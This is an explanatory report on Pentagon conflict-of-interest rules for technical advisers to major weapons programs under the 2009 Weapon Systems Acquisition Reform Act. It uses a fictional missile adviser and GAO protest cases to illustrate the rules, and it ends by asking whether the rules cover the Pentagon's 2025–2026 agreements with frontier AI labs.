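# Conflict-of-interest rules for Pentagon technical advisers under the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, and whether they could work for frontier AI

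## Technical advisers to weapons programs and their conflicts of interest

When the Pentagon buys a large weapon, it pays one company to build it and often pays another to advise on what to build and whether the result works. Section 207 of the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 and the purchasing rule the Pentagon issued in December 2010 to carry it out generally bar the adviser on a major program from also building the weapon. The restriction is meant to prevent organizational conflicts of interest, in which a company's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage in competing for contracts.

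Artificial intelligence raises the same worry. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. An agency that wants to buy such a model, or judge whether it is safe to use, needs advice from people who understand it, but the companies that know most about the models also sell them.

### Who does what in a weapons purchase

A program office, staffed by military officers and civil servants, runs the purchase. Its program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. A contracting officer works alongside them and has the legal authority to sign contracts for the government. The prime contractor holds the main contract to develop or produce the system but rarely makes everything itself. On a missile, the prime might design the airframe and assemble the missile, while subcontractors supply the motor, the warhead and the seeker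 (the sensor in the nose that finds the target).

The office has to tell these companies what it wants and then judge what they deliver, and it often lacks the engineers to do that alone, so it hires some. Their work is called systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA), which is contracted advice that supports a government purchase. The Department of Defense's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2010), the notice that announced the Pentagon's rule, lists ten examples, including deriving requirements, assessing technologies, estimating costs, writing specifications, directing other contractors and evaluating test data. Programs often need this help before they formally become major programs, so the adviser may be at work before there is a design or a builder.

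Conflicts of interest arise mainly because many advisers belong to companies that also manufacture products. According to an article published by the NCMA, a professional association for contract managers, the problem became harder as agencies contracted out more of their advisory and technical work and the defense industry consolidated. A merger can put an adviser and a manufacturer under one owner.

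### An adviser with a factory

Suppose the Navy hires a fictional company, Calder Engineering, to advise on a new anti-ship missile. Calder's sister company makes infrared seekers, which find a ship by its heat, while rival firms make radar seekers. An infrared seeker gives off no signal for the target to detect, but cloud and fog degrade its performance. A radar seeker works through bad weather, but an enemy can detect its signal and jam it.

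Calder's first job is to help write the requirements, including how much weight the Navy should give to performance in fog and how much to emitting no signals. Reasonable engineers could disagree about this. If Calder drafts a requirement that the missile emit nothing on its final approach, it rules out every radar seeker before the competition begins, and the requirement will look like an ordinary technical judgment.

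Lawyers call this a conflict of *biased ground rules*. The standard definitions come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also rules on companies' protests against contract awards. Under GAO's *L-3 Services, Inc.* (2009), this conflict arises when a firm's work on one government contract has in some sense let it set the rules for another, for instance by writing its specifications. The concern is that the firm could skew the competition toward itself "whether intentionally or not". Calder's engineers could do so unintentionally, since they may have spent their careers around infrared seekers and may sincerely believe in them.

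Next the Navy wants to know what the missile will cost and how risky each technology is. To answer, Calder needs the Navy's budget, its private ranking of priorities, and perhaps the rivals' cost figures and test results. Even if Calder's estimates are flawless, any of this information that reaches the sister company could let it price its bid knowing what the Navy can afford and where the competition is weak. GAO calls this *unequal access to information* and treats it only as a question of competitive advantage, not bias.

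Calder then helps score the bids, one of which includes the group's infrared seeker. If that bid wins, Calder will be evaluating its own group's work for years, because the Navy also wants help supervising development and interpreting the test results.

A small bias in an adviser's judgment can change a test result. Suppose the Navy requires the missile to hit at least 80 percent of the time. It fires twelve missiles and nine hit, so the missile fails with 75 percent. But if the heat source on the target boat went out during two of the three misses, those shots arguably should not count, and the missile passes with nine hits out of ten, or 90 percent. The evidence may be unclear on whether the heat source failed first or the seeker lost a working one, and Calder's decision about whether to count those shots determines whether the missile passes.

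This is called *impaired objectivity*, which means that a firm's competing interests could undermine its ability to give the government impartial advice. GAO's test, as quoted in JD Supra's *Bid Protest Minute*, is whether the firm can make judgments or recommendations that directly influence "its own wellbeing". The law firm Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026) also includes an adviser that could make its competitors lose. If a radar seeker had won the missile contract, Calder would have had a reason to count all three misses, because a failing seeker might lead to a new competition.

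The example establishes an opportunity and a motive. It does not establish that real engineers act on them, which is a matter for evidence.

### Two real disputes

In its draft rule of April 2010, the Department of Defense (2010) traced the three categories to a 1995 GAO decision, Aetna Government Health Plans, though the problem is older. GAO has since used the categories to sort protests, and two of those protests show how they work in real cases. Both concerned information technology and engineering services, but the same general rules apply to weapons.

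In L-3 Services, the Air Force wanted to replace 24 contracts for running networks at seven bases with a single one. It first bought planning help through an Army order, on which SI International, a subcontractor, supplied one person. The order barred the planners from competing for the larger contract, and in April 2005 the Air Force contracting officer agreed that their conflict of interest could not be fixed. In June 2006 he changed his mind. An affiliate of SI then joined the General Dynamics team, which won with a proposed price of $271 million; L-3 had proposed $244 million.

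The contracting officer reasoned that SI had worked on the business case and that there was a "clean break" between that work and drafting the statement of work. GAO found no such break. Monthly reports that the contracting officer had not considered showed that the planners started on the statement of work ahead of schedule, at the Air Force's direction. GAO upheld L-3's protest on biased ground rules because SI had been in a position to slant them, though GAO did not find that it had. GAO also upheld the complaint about unequal access to information, because the Air Force did not receive drafts of the plans meant to prevent leaks until the work they covered was over. It rejected the impaired-objectivity claim because the business relationships behind it were too remote.

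In GAO's *MANDEX, Inc* (2023), a Navy office had given Imagine One a management-support order fifteen days before bids were due on a separate engineering order, which the firm also won. The Navy argued that the firm had done nothing substantive in those fifteen days beyond signing in its staff. GAO replied that the Navy should instead have examined what non-public information the firm could see, which it had not done. GAO also faulted the Navy for ruling out any possibility that the firm's management work would impair its objectivity about its engineering work.

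Both cases reached GAO because a losing bidder complained, so GAO will usually not review a conflict that no competitor notices. When it does review one, it defers to the agency unless the agency's conclusion was unreasonable, so it will usually accept the decision of an official who examined the conflict with reasonable care.

### Avoidance, neutralization and mitigation

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing, covers these conflicts in subpart 9.5. The current edition, *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026), directs contracting officers to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant potential conflicts before awarding a contract. The subpart does not define these three verbs, so their meaning comes from practice and later rulemaking.

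Avoidance means keeping a company out of one of the two roles. A 2011 proposal to rewrite the FAR, which the agencies later withdrew, described avoidance as action that prevents a conflict from arising, according to Mondaq's *Proposed FAR Rule Would Overhaul Government-Wide Organizational Conflict of Interest Coverage*. The Navy could avoid the Calder problem by hiring an adviser that owns no factory. *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a more recent proposal from the DoD, GSA, and NASA, suggests the less restrictive options of writing the adviser's tasks so that they need no subjective judgment, or taking advice from more than one firm.

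Neutralization lets the adviser keep its role but removes the incentive to give biased advice, usually by limiting future contracts. For example, Calder could keep its advisory job if its group agreed not to supply the missile's seeker until the Navy had awarded the first production contract. The group would then gain nothing on that contract from a requirement for silence. The line between neutralization and avoidance is blurry. When the Department of Defense answered comments on its 2010 rule, it discussed the rule's limit on future contracting under the heading of avoidance, which makes sense because the company ends up with one role either way.

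Mitigation lets the company hold both roles with safeguards. The Department of Defense defines it as any action taken to minimize a conflict, but in practice it means a written plan that becomes part of the contract. Calder might put its advisers in a separate building, keep the sister company from seeing their files, and have somebody else score infrared seekers.

The best-known safeguard is the firewall, a barrier that stops information from passing between two parts of a company. It suits unequal access to information, where the harm comes from a leak. It does much less for impaired objectivity, because Calder's advisers know who owns the seeker factory even if they never see its files. Arnold & Porter's *The Draft OCI Rule* (2011) recounts that under the Pentagon's 2010 draft, a firewall alone was appropriate only for conflicts over access to non-public information. Addressing biased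 judgment requires changing who makes the judgments or who profits from them.

### What the general rules required before 2009

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) already barred certain advisers when Congress acted in 2009. The bar dates from 1983, according to the source notes in *Part 9* (2025), a markup of the text by the law firm Schwabe, and its wording in the October 2002 edition is nearly the same as today's. The subpart containing it covers every kind of purchase and applies to both nonprofit and commercial contractors.

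Its strictest provision covers firms that provide systems engineering and technical direction for a system without overall responsibility for developing or producing it. Such a firm may not supply the system or any of its major components, or work as a subcontractor or consultant to a supplier. The regulation's stated reason is that the firm has great influence over the system's basic concepts and should not be able to favor its own products. Systems engineering here means determining specifications, resolving interface problems, developing test requirements, evaluating test data and supervising design. Technical direction means developing work statements, determining parameters, directing other contractors and settling technical disputes.

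The scope of the ban depends on what counts as the system. In one example from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a company advises the Navy on the powerplant for a group of submarines. It cannot sell turbines or propellers for them, but it can sell the fire-control and navigation equipment, because the system is the powerplant, not the submarine. If the Navy had hired Calder to advise only on the missile's launcher, its group could have kept selling seekers.

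Other provisions deal with narrower tasks:

- A firm that helps prepare the work statement for a competitive purchase may not supply what the agency buys with it. There are exceptions where the firm is the sole source, where it took part in the development and design work, or where more than one contractor helped with the statement.
- A firm may not evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". This is a duty to mitigate and not a ban.
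- An adviser that sees other companies' proprietary information must sign agreements with them to protect it and to use it for nothing else.

The FAR exempts developers on the grounds that agencies normally choose firms that have done the most advanced work in the field, and those firms will design around what they already know. It treats the resulting advantage as unavoidable and therefore not unfair. The restriction applies to firms that shape a purchase as advisers and then seek to sell into it, not to firms whose expertise comes from building things.

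But the general rules left a good deal of leeway. The strict bar applied to a firm that performed "substantially all" of the listed activities, so an adviser that did only some of them could fall outside it. Restrictions had to end at a fixed date or event, which could be as early as the first production contract or as late as the end of the system's life. In situations the rules didn't list, contracting officers were to use "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion". An agency head could waive any of the rules by finding in writing that applying it would not serve the government's interest, and could delegate that power as far down as the head of a contracting activity.

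This general framework is still in force, though its wording is changing. In January 2025, DoD, GSA, and NASA proposed moving the subject to another part of the FAR and writing the three kinds of conflict into the text. A government-wide overhaul of the FAR later that year set the proposal aside for "subsequent policy", according to a Department of Commerce notice (2025). Pentagon contracting officers have used the overhauled version since February 2026, under the Department of Defense memorandum *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). The memorandum keeps the separate, stricter rule for major weapons programs, including its ban on waivers.

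## What the 2009 law and the Pentagon's rule require

In Section 207 of the *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009* (2009), Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to rewrite the Pentagon's purchasing rules and listed what the new rules had to contain. The section does not itself restrict any company. The restriction binds an adviser only when a contracting officer puts a clause containing it into the adviser's contract. The Pentagon's rule therefore contains much of what matters in practice, including who counts as an adviser and how a company can get out of the restriction.

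### What Congress ordered

The act became law on May 22, 2009. Section 207(a) gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to "provide uniform guidance and tighten existing requirements" on organizational conflicts of interest in major defense acquisition programs, so the deadline fell in mid-February 2010. The Pentagon held a public meeting in December 2009, published a draft in April 2010 and issued the final rule on December 29, 2010, more than ten months late.

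The draft rule would have covered conflicts of interest in all Pentagon purchases. The Department of Defense narrowed the final version to what section 207 required. A separate team was already drafting general rules for the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the department decided that reconciling the two would cause more delay and confusion.

Section 207(b) sets the minimum contents of the rule. To begin with, the Pentagon had to "address" conflicts that could arise in four situations:

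- The Pentagon hires a lead system integrator, a company that manages the purchase of a system that others mostly build, and later awards follow-on contracts, particularly for production.
- One company owns both a unit that advises on a program and a unit that is competing to be its prime contractor or to supply a major subsystem or component.
- A prime contractor awards major subsystem contracts to its own affiliates, particularly for integrating software or developing a proprietary software architecture.
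- Contractors carry out technical evaluations on a program, or help with them.

Two items on this list would apply to Calder, the fictional adviser whose sister company makes missile seekers, because its corporate group both advises and competes and its engineers help score the bids.

Congress used the word "address" without specifying whether the Pentagon should ban these arrangements, allow them under safeguards or just have officials consider them.

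Paragraph (2) is firmer about advice. It requires the Pentagon to get its advice on systems architecture (how the parts of a system fit together) and systems engineering from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) "or other sources independent of the prime contractor". The government provides most of the funding for FFRDCs, but outside organizations run them. They accept limits on commercial work in return for a long-term advisory role. The Pentagon can instead use a commercial firm, as long as it is independent of the prime contractor.

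Paragraph (3) requires every SETA contract on a major program to prohibit the contractor "or any affiliate" from taking part as a prime contractor or major subcontractor in developing or constructing a weapon system under that program. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, so Calder's sister company is an affiliate.

Paragraph (4) let the Pentagon create "limited exceptions" to both the independent-advice requirement and the bar. The exceptions had to be necessary to keep the Pentagon's access to advice from highly qualified contractors with experience in the field, and the advice still had to come from objective and unbiased sources. Congress left the Pentagon to work out how a company with a stake in the outcome could meet that second condition.

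Congress also gave the Panel on Contracting Integrity, a standing body, 90 days to recommend measures to the Pentagon. The Secretary had to consider any findings from two government offices that were reviewing the general rules, one responsible for procurement policy and the other for ethics. Neither office had issued recommendations when the final rule came out.

### Whether the rule covers the program

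The Pentagon's rule is in section 209.571 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the FAR for Pentagon purchases. Contracting officers currently use the wording in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026), a memorandum the Department of Defense issued under its newer name. Suppose a Navy contracting officer is about to hire Calder to advise on the anti-ship missile and must decide whether the section applies.

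The officer would first check whether section 209.571 covers the program. The section applies to major defense acquisition programs, which in 2010 generally meant programs with an eventual total cost above $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars. It also applies to "pre-major" programs. These are programs in an early phase before Milestone B, the decision that starts full development, that the Pentagon has identified as ones that could become major.

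Congress had mentioned only major programs, but the Department of Defense added the earlier phase because programs often need SETA contractors then. Without the addition, Calder could have drafted the missile's requirements before the rule applied to the program, and its sister company could have sold the seeker afterward.

As worded, section 209.571 still leaves out advisers to a small program that nobody has identified as a potential major one, even if the program later grows past the threshold. Those advisers are subject only to the general FAR rules, which an agency can waive.

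### Whether the work is SETA

The officer then looks at what Calder will do. The Pentagon defines SETA as a combination of activities that develop technical information to support a purchase, and gives ten examples:

- working out the requirements;
- assessing technologies;
- planning how to make the purchase;
- judging the risks;
- estimating what the system will cost;
- writing specifications;
- reviewing how well contractors perform, and independently checking that a system meets its specifications and does its job;
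- directing other contractors' work (apart from that of the adviser's own subcontractors);
- setting test requirements and interpreting the test data;
- drafting work statements.

The list is not exhaustive. The separate definition of "technical assistance" is broader still and includes program management support, analyses and other work involved in running a purchase. Some commenters wanted the department to limit the term to work on choosing contractors and on testing. It refused, saying harmful conflicts can arise in other activities too. It also declined to define the individual activities further, so a contracting officer decides doubtful cases with help from technical experts.

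The draft rule used the phrase "substantially all", which also narrows the general FAR bar, to describe how many of the ten activities a company has to perform. The Department of Defense reported that it changed this to "any" in response to comments, but the final definition does not contain that word and still refers to "a combination of activities". A company that did only one task on the list might argue that one task is not a combination. The department's explanation suggests that one task is enough, and Calder could not make the argument anyway, because it will derive requirements, estimate costs and evaluate test data.

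SETA excludes two kinds of work. The first is design and development work by design and development contractors. This carries over the FAR's exemption for developers, so the sister company could build prototype seekers for the Navy and learn a great deal about the missile without becoming an adviser. The second is preparing work statements when contractors act as representatives of industry, under the supervision and control of government officials. If the Navy invited several missile companies to help draft a work statement and kept control of the draft, those companies could still bid.

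The rule is harder to apply when a single contract mixes advice with development. If the sister company's development contract also included a task to draft test requirements for the whole missile, that task could make the bar apply to the entire group. The guidance that accompanies the rule therefore recommends that contracting officers consider keeping the two kinds of work out of the same task order or contract, though an officer can decide otherwise.

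### Whom the bar reaches, and from what

If the program is covered and the work is SETA, the contract must bar Calder and its affiliates from developing or producing any weapon system under that program, as a contractor or a major subcontractor. Unless the group obtains an exception, the bar applies even if the sister company has its own managers, buildings and computer network.

The bar applies only to that program. The sister company could keep selling seekers for an Air Force missile in a different program while Calder advised the Navy.

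Within the program, the bar can last longer than the usual FAR restriction, which must end at a fixed date or event, because the standard clause for major programs has no end date. The clause also does not set a time for deciding who is an affiliate. If a missile manufacturer bought Calder halfway through the advisory contract, the manufacturer would become an affiliate and, on the plain wording, the bar would apply to it.

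### What makes a subcontractor major

The bar does not keep an adviser's group out of every job on the program. It applies to the prime contract and to major subcontracts. Under the 2026 text, a subcontract is major if it passes either of two tests:

- It equals or exceeds both 10 percent of the value of the contract it falls under and the certified cost or pricing data threshold.
- It equals or exceeds $55 million.

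The certified cost or pricing data threshold is the contract size above which a company generally must certify the cost figures it gives the government in price negotiations. The Pentagon refers to this threshold by name, without a dollar amount, so the test changes whenever the threshold does. The threshold exempts very small subcontracts, and a $45 million subcontract is far above it.

The table shows how the tests work for seeker subcontracts of two sizes.

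| Prime contract | 10 percent of it | $45 million subcontract | $60 million subcontract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $40 million | Major: 11.25 percent of the prime contract | Major: 15 percent, and above $55 million |
| $2 billion | $200 million | Not major: 2.25 percent, and below $55 million | Major: only 3 percent, but above $55 million |

Ten percent of a $550 million prime contract is $55 million. Under any larger prime contract, a subcontract becomes major at $55 million, even though that is less than 10 percent of the contract's value.

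The draft rule used only the 10 percent threshold. Two commenters called that arbitrary because a company with many millions of dollars of work on a huge program could escape the rule while one with a tiny subcontract on a small program could not. The Department of Defense then added the pricing-data minimum and an upper limit of $50 million, which has since risen to $55 million. The standard clause applies the figure in force on the date of the subcontract, so an adviser that signs today could face a different figure if its affiliate wins a subcontract years later.

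The test measures how important a subcontract is to the program, not how much it could tempt an adviser. A $45 million order is worth as much to Calder's group under a $2 billion prime contract as under a $400 million one, but the bar applies only in the smaller program. The test also applies to each subcontract separately, so the bar would not cover two $40 million subcontracts under the $2 billion contract, although they total $80 million.

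A company that escapes the bar in this way may still be barred under the general rules in the FAR, whose own bar on systems engineering advisers has no minimum size for subcontracts. Section 209.571 overrides the FAR where the two conflict, and the Department of Defense described subcontractors that are not major as exempt. It did not say whether that exemption also covers the FAR's bar, so a cautious contracting officer would check both.

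### How the bar gets into the contract

The contracting officer uses two standard texts. A provision appears in the solicitation that companies read before they bid, and a clause becomes part of the contract.

The provision, DFARS 252.209-7008, notifies bidders that the work is SETA for a major or pre-major program and that the winner and its affiliates may not later be the prime contractor or a major subcontractor. A bidder that wants an exception has to submit with its offer a plan for mitigating its conflict of interest. Calder's group therefore has to choose between advising and building, or ask to do both, before it knows whether it will win the advisory contract.

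The clause, DFARS 252.209-7009, contains the bar itself. The bar does not apply if the government has approved a mitigation plan and put it into the contract, but complying with the plan is then a material requirement of the contract. If Calder broke its plan, for instance by letting an engineer with a bonus tied to seeker sales score the seekers, the government could reimpose the bar on the whole group, in addition to using its ordinary remedies for breach of contract. This would not be automatic, because the clause provides only that a breach "may" lead to the bar.

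### Why there is an exception but no waiver

Under section 209.571-7, the bar "cannot be waived," and the next paragraph describes when it does not apply. These provisions are consistent because a waiver and an exception are based on different findings.

The only test for a FAR waiver is whether it serves the government's interest. An official could accept that an adviser is biased and still grant the waiver because the Navy needs that adviser, perhaps for an urgent program. The Department of Defense deliberately left waivers out of its rule because the statute requires the contractor to be able to give objective and unbiased advice, and a waiver would let the department go without that.

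An exception is available only if the head of the contracting activity, the senior official in charge of a purchasing organization, determines both of the following:

- An exception is necessary because the Pentagon needs the "domain experience and expertise" of the highly qualified company that is about to win the advisory contract.
- Under the agreed plan for resolving the conflict, that company will be able to give objective and unbiased advice without any limit on its future part in development and production.

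The draft did not require a finding of need from the head of the contracting activity. The department tightened the exception after several commenters objected that it was broader than Congress had intended.

One commenter proposed a stricter test of need, under which the official would also have to find that no other source had the necessary expertise. The department did not adopt it. So the Navy would only have to show that it needed what Calder knew about seekers, even if two or three other firms knew much of the same.

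The finding about objectivity is harder to make honestly. The Navy's official would have to conclude that Calder can write fair requirements for a seeker that its sister company hopes to sell and is still allowed to sell. The Department of Defense did not list which safeguards would be enough. Since a firewall does little about biased judgment, the plan would probably have to give certain judgments, such as how to weigh infrared against radar, to someone other than Calder.

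The head of the contracting activity has to make the decision and cannot delegate it. An official of the same rank can hold the waiver power under the FAR, so the two rules differ mainly in what the official has to find.

The wording also limits when an exception is possible, because both findings concern the "apparently successful offeror", the company in line to win the advisory contract. The section has no procedure for a company that accepts the bar, advises for three years and then wants an exception. But the pressure to let an adviser build could well grow over time, as the adviser learns more about the program and rivals drop out.

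The text does not require the official to put the findings in writing or publish them, but the mitigation plan becomes part of the contract. The official also does not have to notify Congress, whereas the Pentagon must do so after waiving its separate restriction on consultants with certain foreign clients, such as the Chinese government.

The Department of Defense did not seem to expect requests for exceptions to be rare. Under the final rule, a company files a mitigation plan for SETA work only if it wants an exception, so the department's paperwork estimate is also an estimate of requests. The department assumed 150 respondents and 750 responses a year, at 20 hours per response, for a total of 15,000 hours. (The notice also lists three responses per respondent, which would make 450 responses.) The estimate does not include how many requests the department expected to approve.

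### Where the rule departs from the statute

Congress permitted exceptions to both the bar and the requirement for independent advice, but the Pentagon created an exception only to the bar. Section 209.571-7(a) requires agencies, without exception, to get advice on systems architecture and systems engineering for major and pre-major programs from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) or other sources independent of the program's contractor.

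The two requirements fit together awkwardly. If the Navy grants Calder an exception and Calder's group then wins the prime contract for the missile, the bar no longer applies to Calder, but Calder is no longer independent of the prime contractor in any ordinary sense. On a strict reading, the Navy would have to get its advice on architecture and systems engineering from someone else, and Calder could keep only its other tasks, such as estimating costs.

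The Department of Defense may have intended a more generous reading. When a commenter complained that the rule shut out affiliates of production contractors, the department replied that they could still qualify to perform SETA work. That reply fits the strict reading if affiliates do only the tasks that fall outside paragraph (a), but it also fits a reading in which a good enough mitigation plan makes an affiliate independent, and nothing in the section settles which is correct.

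The rule and the statute also differ in what they count as advice. Congress told the Pentagon to address conflicts of interest at companies that provide professional services or management support while competing to build weapon systems, but it required a bar only for systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA). The Pentagon's rule keeps that limit but defines technical assistance to include program management support, so the bar also covers some management work.

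### Conflicts that the bar does not cover

Contracting officers have much more freedom with other conflicts on major programs. They have to consider three of the situations Congress listed, but they don't have to prohibit any of them: common ownership of advisers and competitors, a prime contractor's awards to its own affiliates, and contractors' help with technical evaluation.

Pentagon policy is that officials should generally resolve conflicts in ways that promote competition and preserve access to experienced contractors, and should avoid shrinking the pool of bidders unnecessarily. Purchasing organizations may not impose blanket limits on particular methods of resolving conflicts, such as a ban on firewalls, unless the SETA bar requires it or a particular purchase justifies it. The draft rule had named mitigation as the preferred method. The Department of Defense dropped that preference,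 partly because it might have pushed contracting officers to decide without weighing all the facts. It also rejected a general preference for avoidance, taking the view that any such preference in the 2009 act applies only to SETA contracts.

If a company's mitigation plan isn't good enough, the contracting officer can try another way to resolve the conflict, choose a different company or request a FAR waiver. For purchases above $1 billion, the officer must brief the senior procurement executive before rejecting a plan but doesn't have to brief anyone before accepting one. Accepting a doubtful plan for these purchases therefore takes less work than rejecting it.

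This freedom does not extend to lead system integrators. For them, section 209.571 refers officials to section 209.570, which carries out other legislation. A company acting as lead system integrator on a major system may not have a direct financial interest in developing or building any part of it, with two exceptions. The first applies if the Secretary of Defense certifies to the armed services committees of both houses that the Pentagon selected the company competitively and took steps to prevent a conflict of interest in the selection. The second applies if a subcontractor chose the company as a lower-tier supplier through a process that the company did not control. An adviser under section 209.571 needs only the findings of the head of the contracting activity.

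The Pentagon has also largely stopped creating new lead system integrators. Since October 2010, it may award a contract for that role on a major system only to a company that was already doing the job on that system before January 28, 2008.

### The law as of December 2026

The bar has hardly changed since 2010. The February 2026 memorandum is a class deviation, under which contracting officers use different wording from the published regulation for a whole category of purchases. It took effect on February 17 and stays in force until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. The published DFARS paragraph that contains the bar and the exception, *Systems engineering and technical assistance contracts*, differs from the 2026 version only in phrasing, such as "shall" where the new version has "must".

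The rest of the section differs little from the 2010 text. Besides having a higher subcontract figure, the 2026 section defines a lead system integrator and a major subcontractor itself, where the 2010 version referred readers to the clauses. It also omits the 2010 definition of a major defense acquisition program, which cited the U.S. Code. The solicitation provision still carries its original date of December 2010, while the contract clause dates from May 2019.

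The 2026 text still names section 207 as its source, and both the provision and the clause cite paragraph (b)(3) as the reason for the bar. The Pentagon therefore treats that paragraph as still in force.

The general rules in the FAR are less settled. In 2010 the Pentagon narrowed its own rule to leave room for a rewrite of the FAR rules, which was proposed in April 2011. DoD, GSA and NASA withdrew that proposal in March 2021 because so much time had passed (*Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, 2021). In 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which required changes to the FAR.

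DoD, GSA, and NASA issued the January 2025 proposal in response to that law. It would put the general rules in a new subpart 3.12, according to the law firm Crowell's *FAR Council Proposes Substantial Changes to OCI Regulations* (2025). Five days after the proposal appeared, a new administration froze pending regulations for review. The proposal was still on the list of planned rules published in the Federal Register (2025) that September, but the agencies have not finalized it.

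Meanwhile, the agencies began to rewrite the entire FAR. The interim text of Part 9, posted on the government's *FAR Overhaul* page, keeps the general conflict rules in subpart 9.5, under headings for waivers, systems engineering advisers, work statements and evaluation services.

Permanent rules are now going through public comment. The agencies plan 12 proposed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The first four came out on June 23, 2026. One of them covers Part 3, on improper business practices and personal conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* (2026). Part 9 followed on September 18 in a second set of four, with a 31-day comment period according to the blog Bureaucracy Times's *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

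The September proposal is not final either. On October 1, Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that Kevin Rhodes was staying on in a limited role to help complete the overhaul. The aim is to finish by the end of 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Wiley also warns that the formal proposals go further than the interim text and have absorbed other pending rules. The interim version of subpart 9.5 is thus an unreliable guide to the final one, and the January 2025 plan to move the general rules could still return in some form.

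A new Part 9 would not by itself remove the bar on advisers to major weapons programs, because section 209.571 overrides the FAR wherever the two are inconsistent. It could still affect how the bar works. Section 209.571 relies on specific FAR paragraphs for the two exclusions from the definition of SETA and for the waiver available in other conflicts. If the agencies renumber or rewrite those paragraphs, the Pentagon will have to revise section 209.571 to match. Until the changes are complete, a contracting officer may have to check which version of the FAR governs a contract, since older contracts can stay under the original text while newer ones follow the interim or final rules.

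## Whether the rule covers Pentagon agreements with AI labs

The bar on advisers almost certainly does not apply to the agreements the Pentagon signed with frontier AI labs in 2025, and probably does not apply to those it announced in 2026. The 2025 agreements are too small to be major programs, they are not ordinary procurement contracts, and most of the work is building a product. Any one of these facts would probably keep the agreements outside section 209.571.

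### What the Pentagon agreed with the labs

Press reports described each 2025 award as a prototype other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million, and the official notices confirm this. (An other transaction agreement is a deal for research or prototypes that is largely outside the FAR and DFARS.) The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists one for OpenAI to develop prototype AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains", and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists nearly identical ones for Anthropic, Google and a company named AIQ Phase LLC. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made all four awards. On July 14, the CDAO (2025) named the recipients as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed.

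The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to each company, about 1 percent of that amount. The notices gave July 2026 as the expected end date, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a copy of the public record for OpenAI's award, shows an end date of June 2027 and still about $2 million committed as of March 2026.

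In February 2026, the Pentagon and OpenAI amended their agreement so that OpenAI would place engineers with military units to help staff use the system. Biddle (2026) reported this in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but doesn't state what the agreements are worth or what legal form they take. Two months later, Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that Congress had received almost no details, and asked for the full text of the agreements.

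Anthropic was not among the eight. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon has designated the company a supply-chain risk and by September was preparing to move all classified work off its models. That leaves one fewer lab to supply classified systems or advise on them.

| Agreement | Legal form | Published value |
|---|---|---|
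| OpenAI, June 2025 | Prototype other transaction | Up to $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google and xAI, July 2025 | Prototype other transaction | Up to $200 million each |
| Eight companies, May 2026 | Not published | Not published |

### The spending threshold

A program is major if the Secretary of Defense designates it as one, or if its expected cost exceeds either $300 million for research, development and testing or $1.8 billion for procurement, both in 1990 dollars. The Pentagon's acquisition instructions have restated these statutory limits as $525 million and $3.065 billion in 2020 dollars.

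Those figures may now be too low. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, raised several key acquisition thresholds, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If it also raised the major-program limits, the labs' agreements are even further below them.

Each $200 million ceiling is less than 40 percent of the $525 million research limit, but the four together come to $800 million, which would exceed the limit even after adjusting for inflation since 2020. So it matters whether the Pentagon regards the four awards as a single program, and it doesn't seem to. It made them separately, and the OpenAI record has "None" in the field for a defense program. The Pentagon also initially committed only about $8 million across the four awards.

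Some projects don't count as major programs, however much they cost. Congress has excluded projects on the Pentagon's fast-track paths for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and the Pentagon generally doesn't treat programs on its separate software path as major either. Briefing Papers explains that Congress listed expensive fast-track projects alongside major programs when it wanted a 2026 provision on repair data to cover them. Section 209.571 doesn't list them. A frontier AI system bought through one of these paths could cost billions of dollars without triggering the bar.

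### The legal form of the agreement

The adviser bar takes effect through a contract clause that the DFARS requires. Other transaction agreements come from a separate statute. Congress created them partly to attract companies that don't normally sell to the military and don't want the accounting and intellectual-property terms of an ordinary contract.

This gap would remain even if the labs' agreements were much larger. Suppose a $5 billion prototype agreement between the Pentagon and a lab included a task to draft requirements for a new bomber's software. The bomber would be a major program and the task would resemble SETA, but the DFARS would not require the official who signed the agreement to include the bar.

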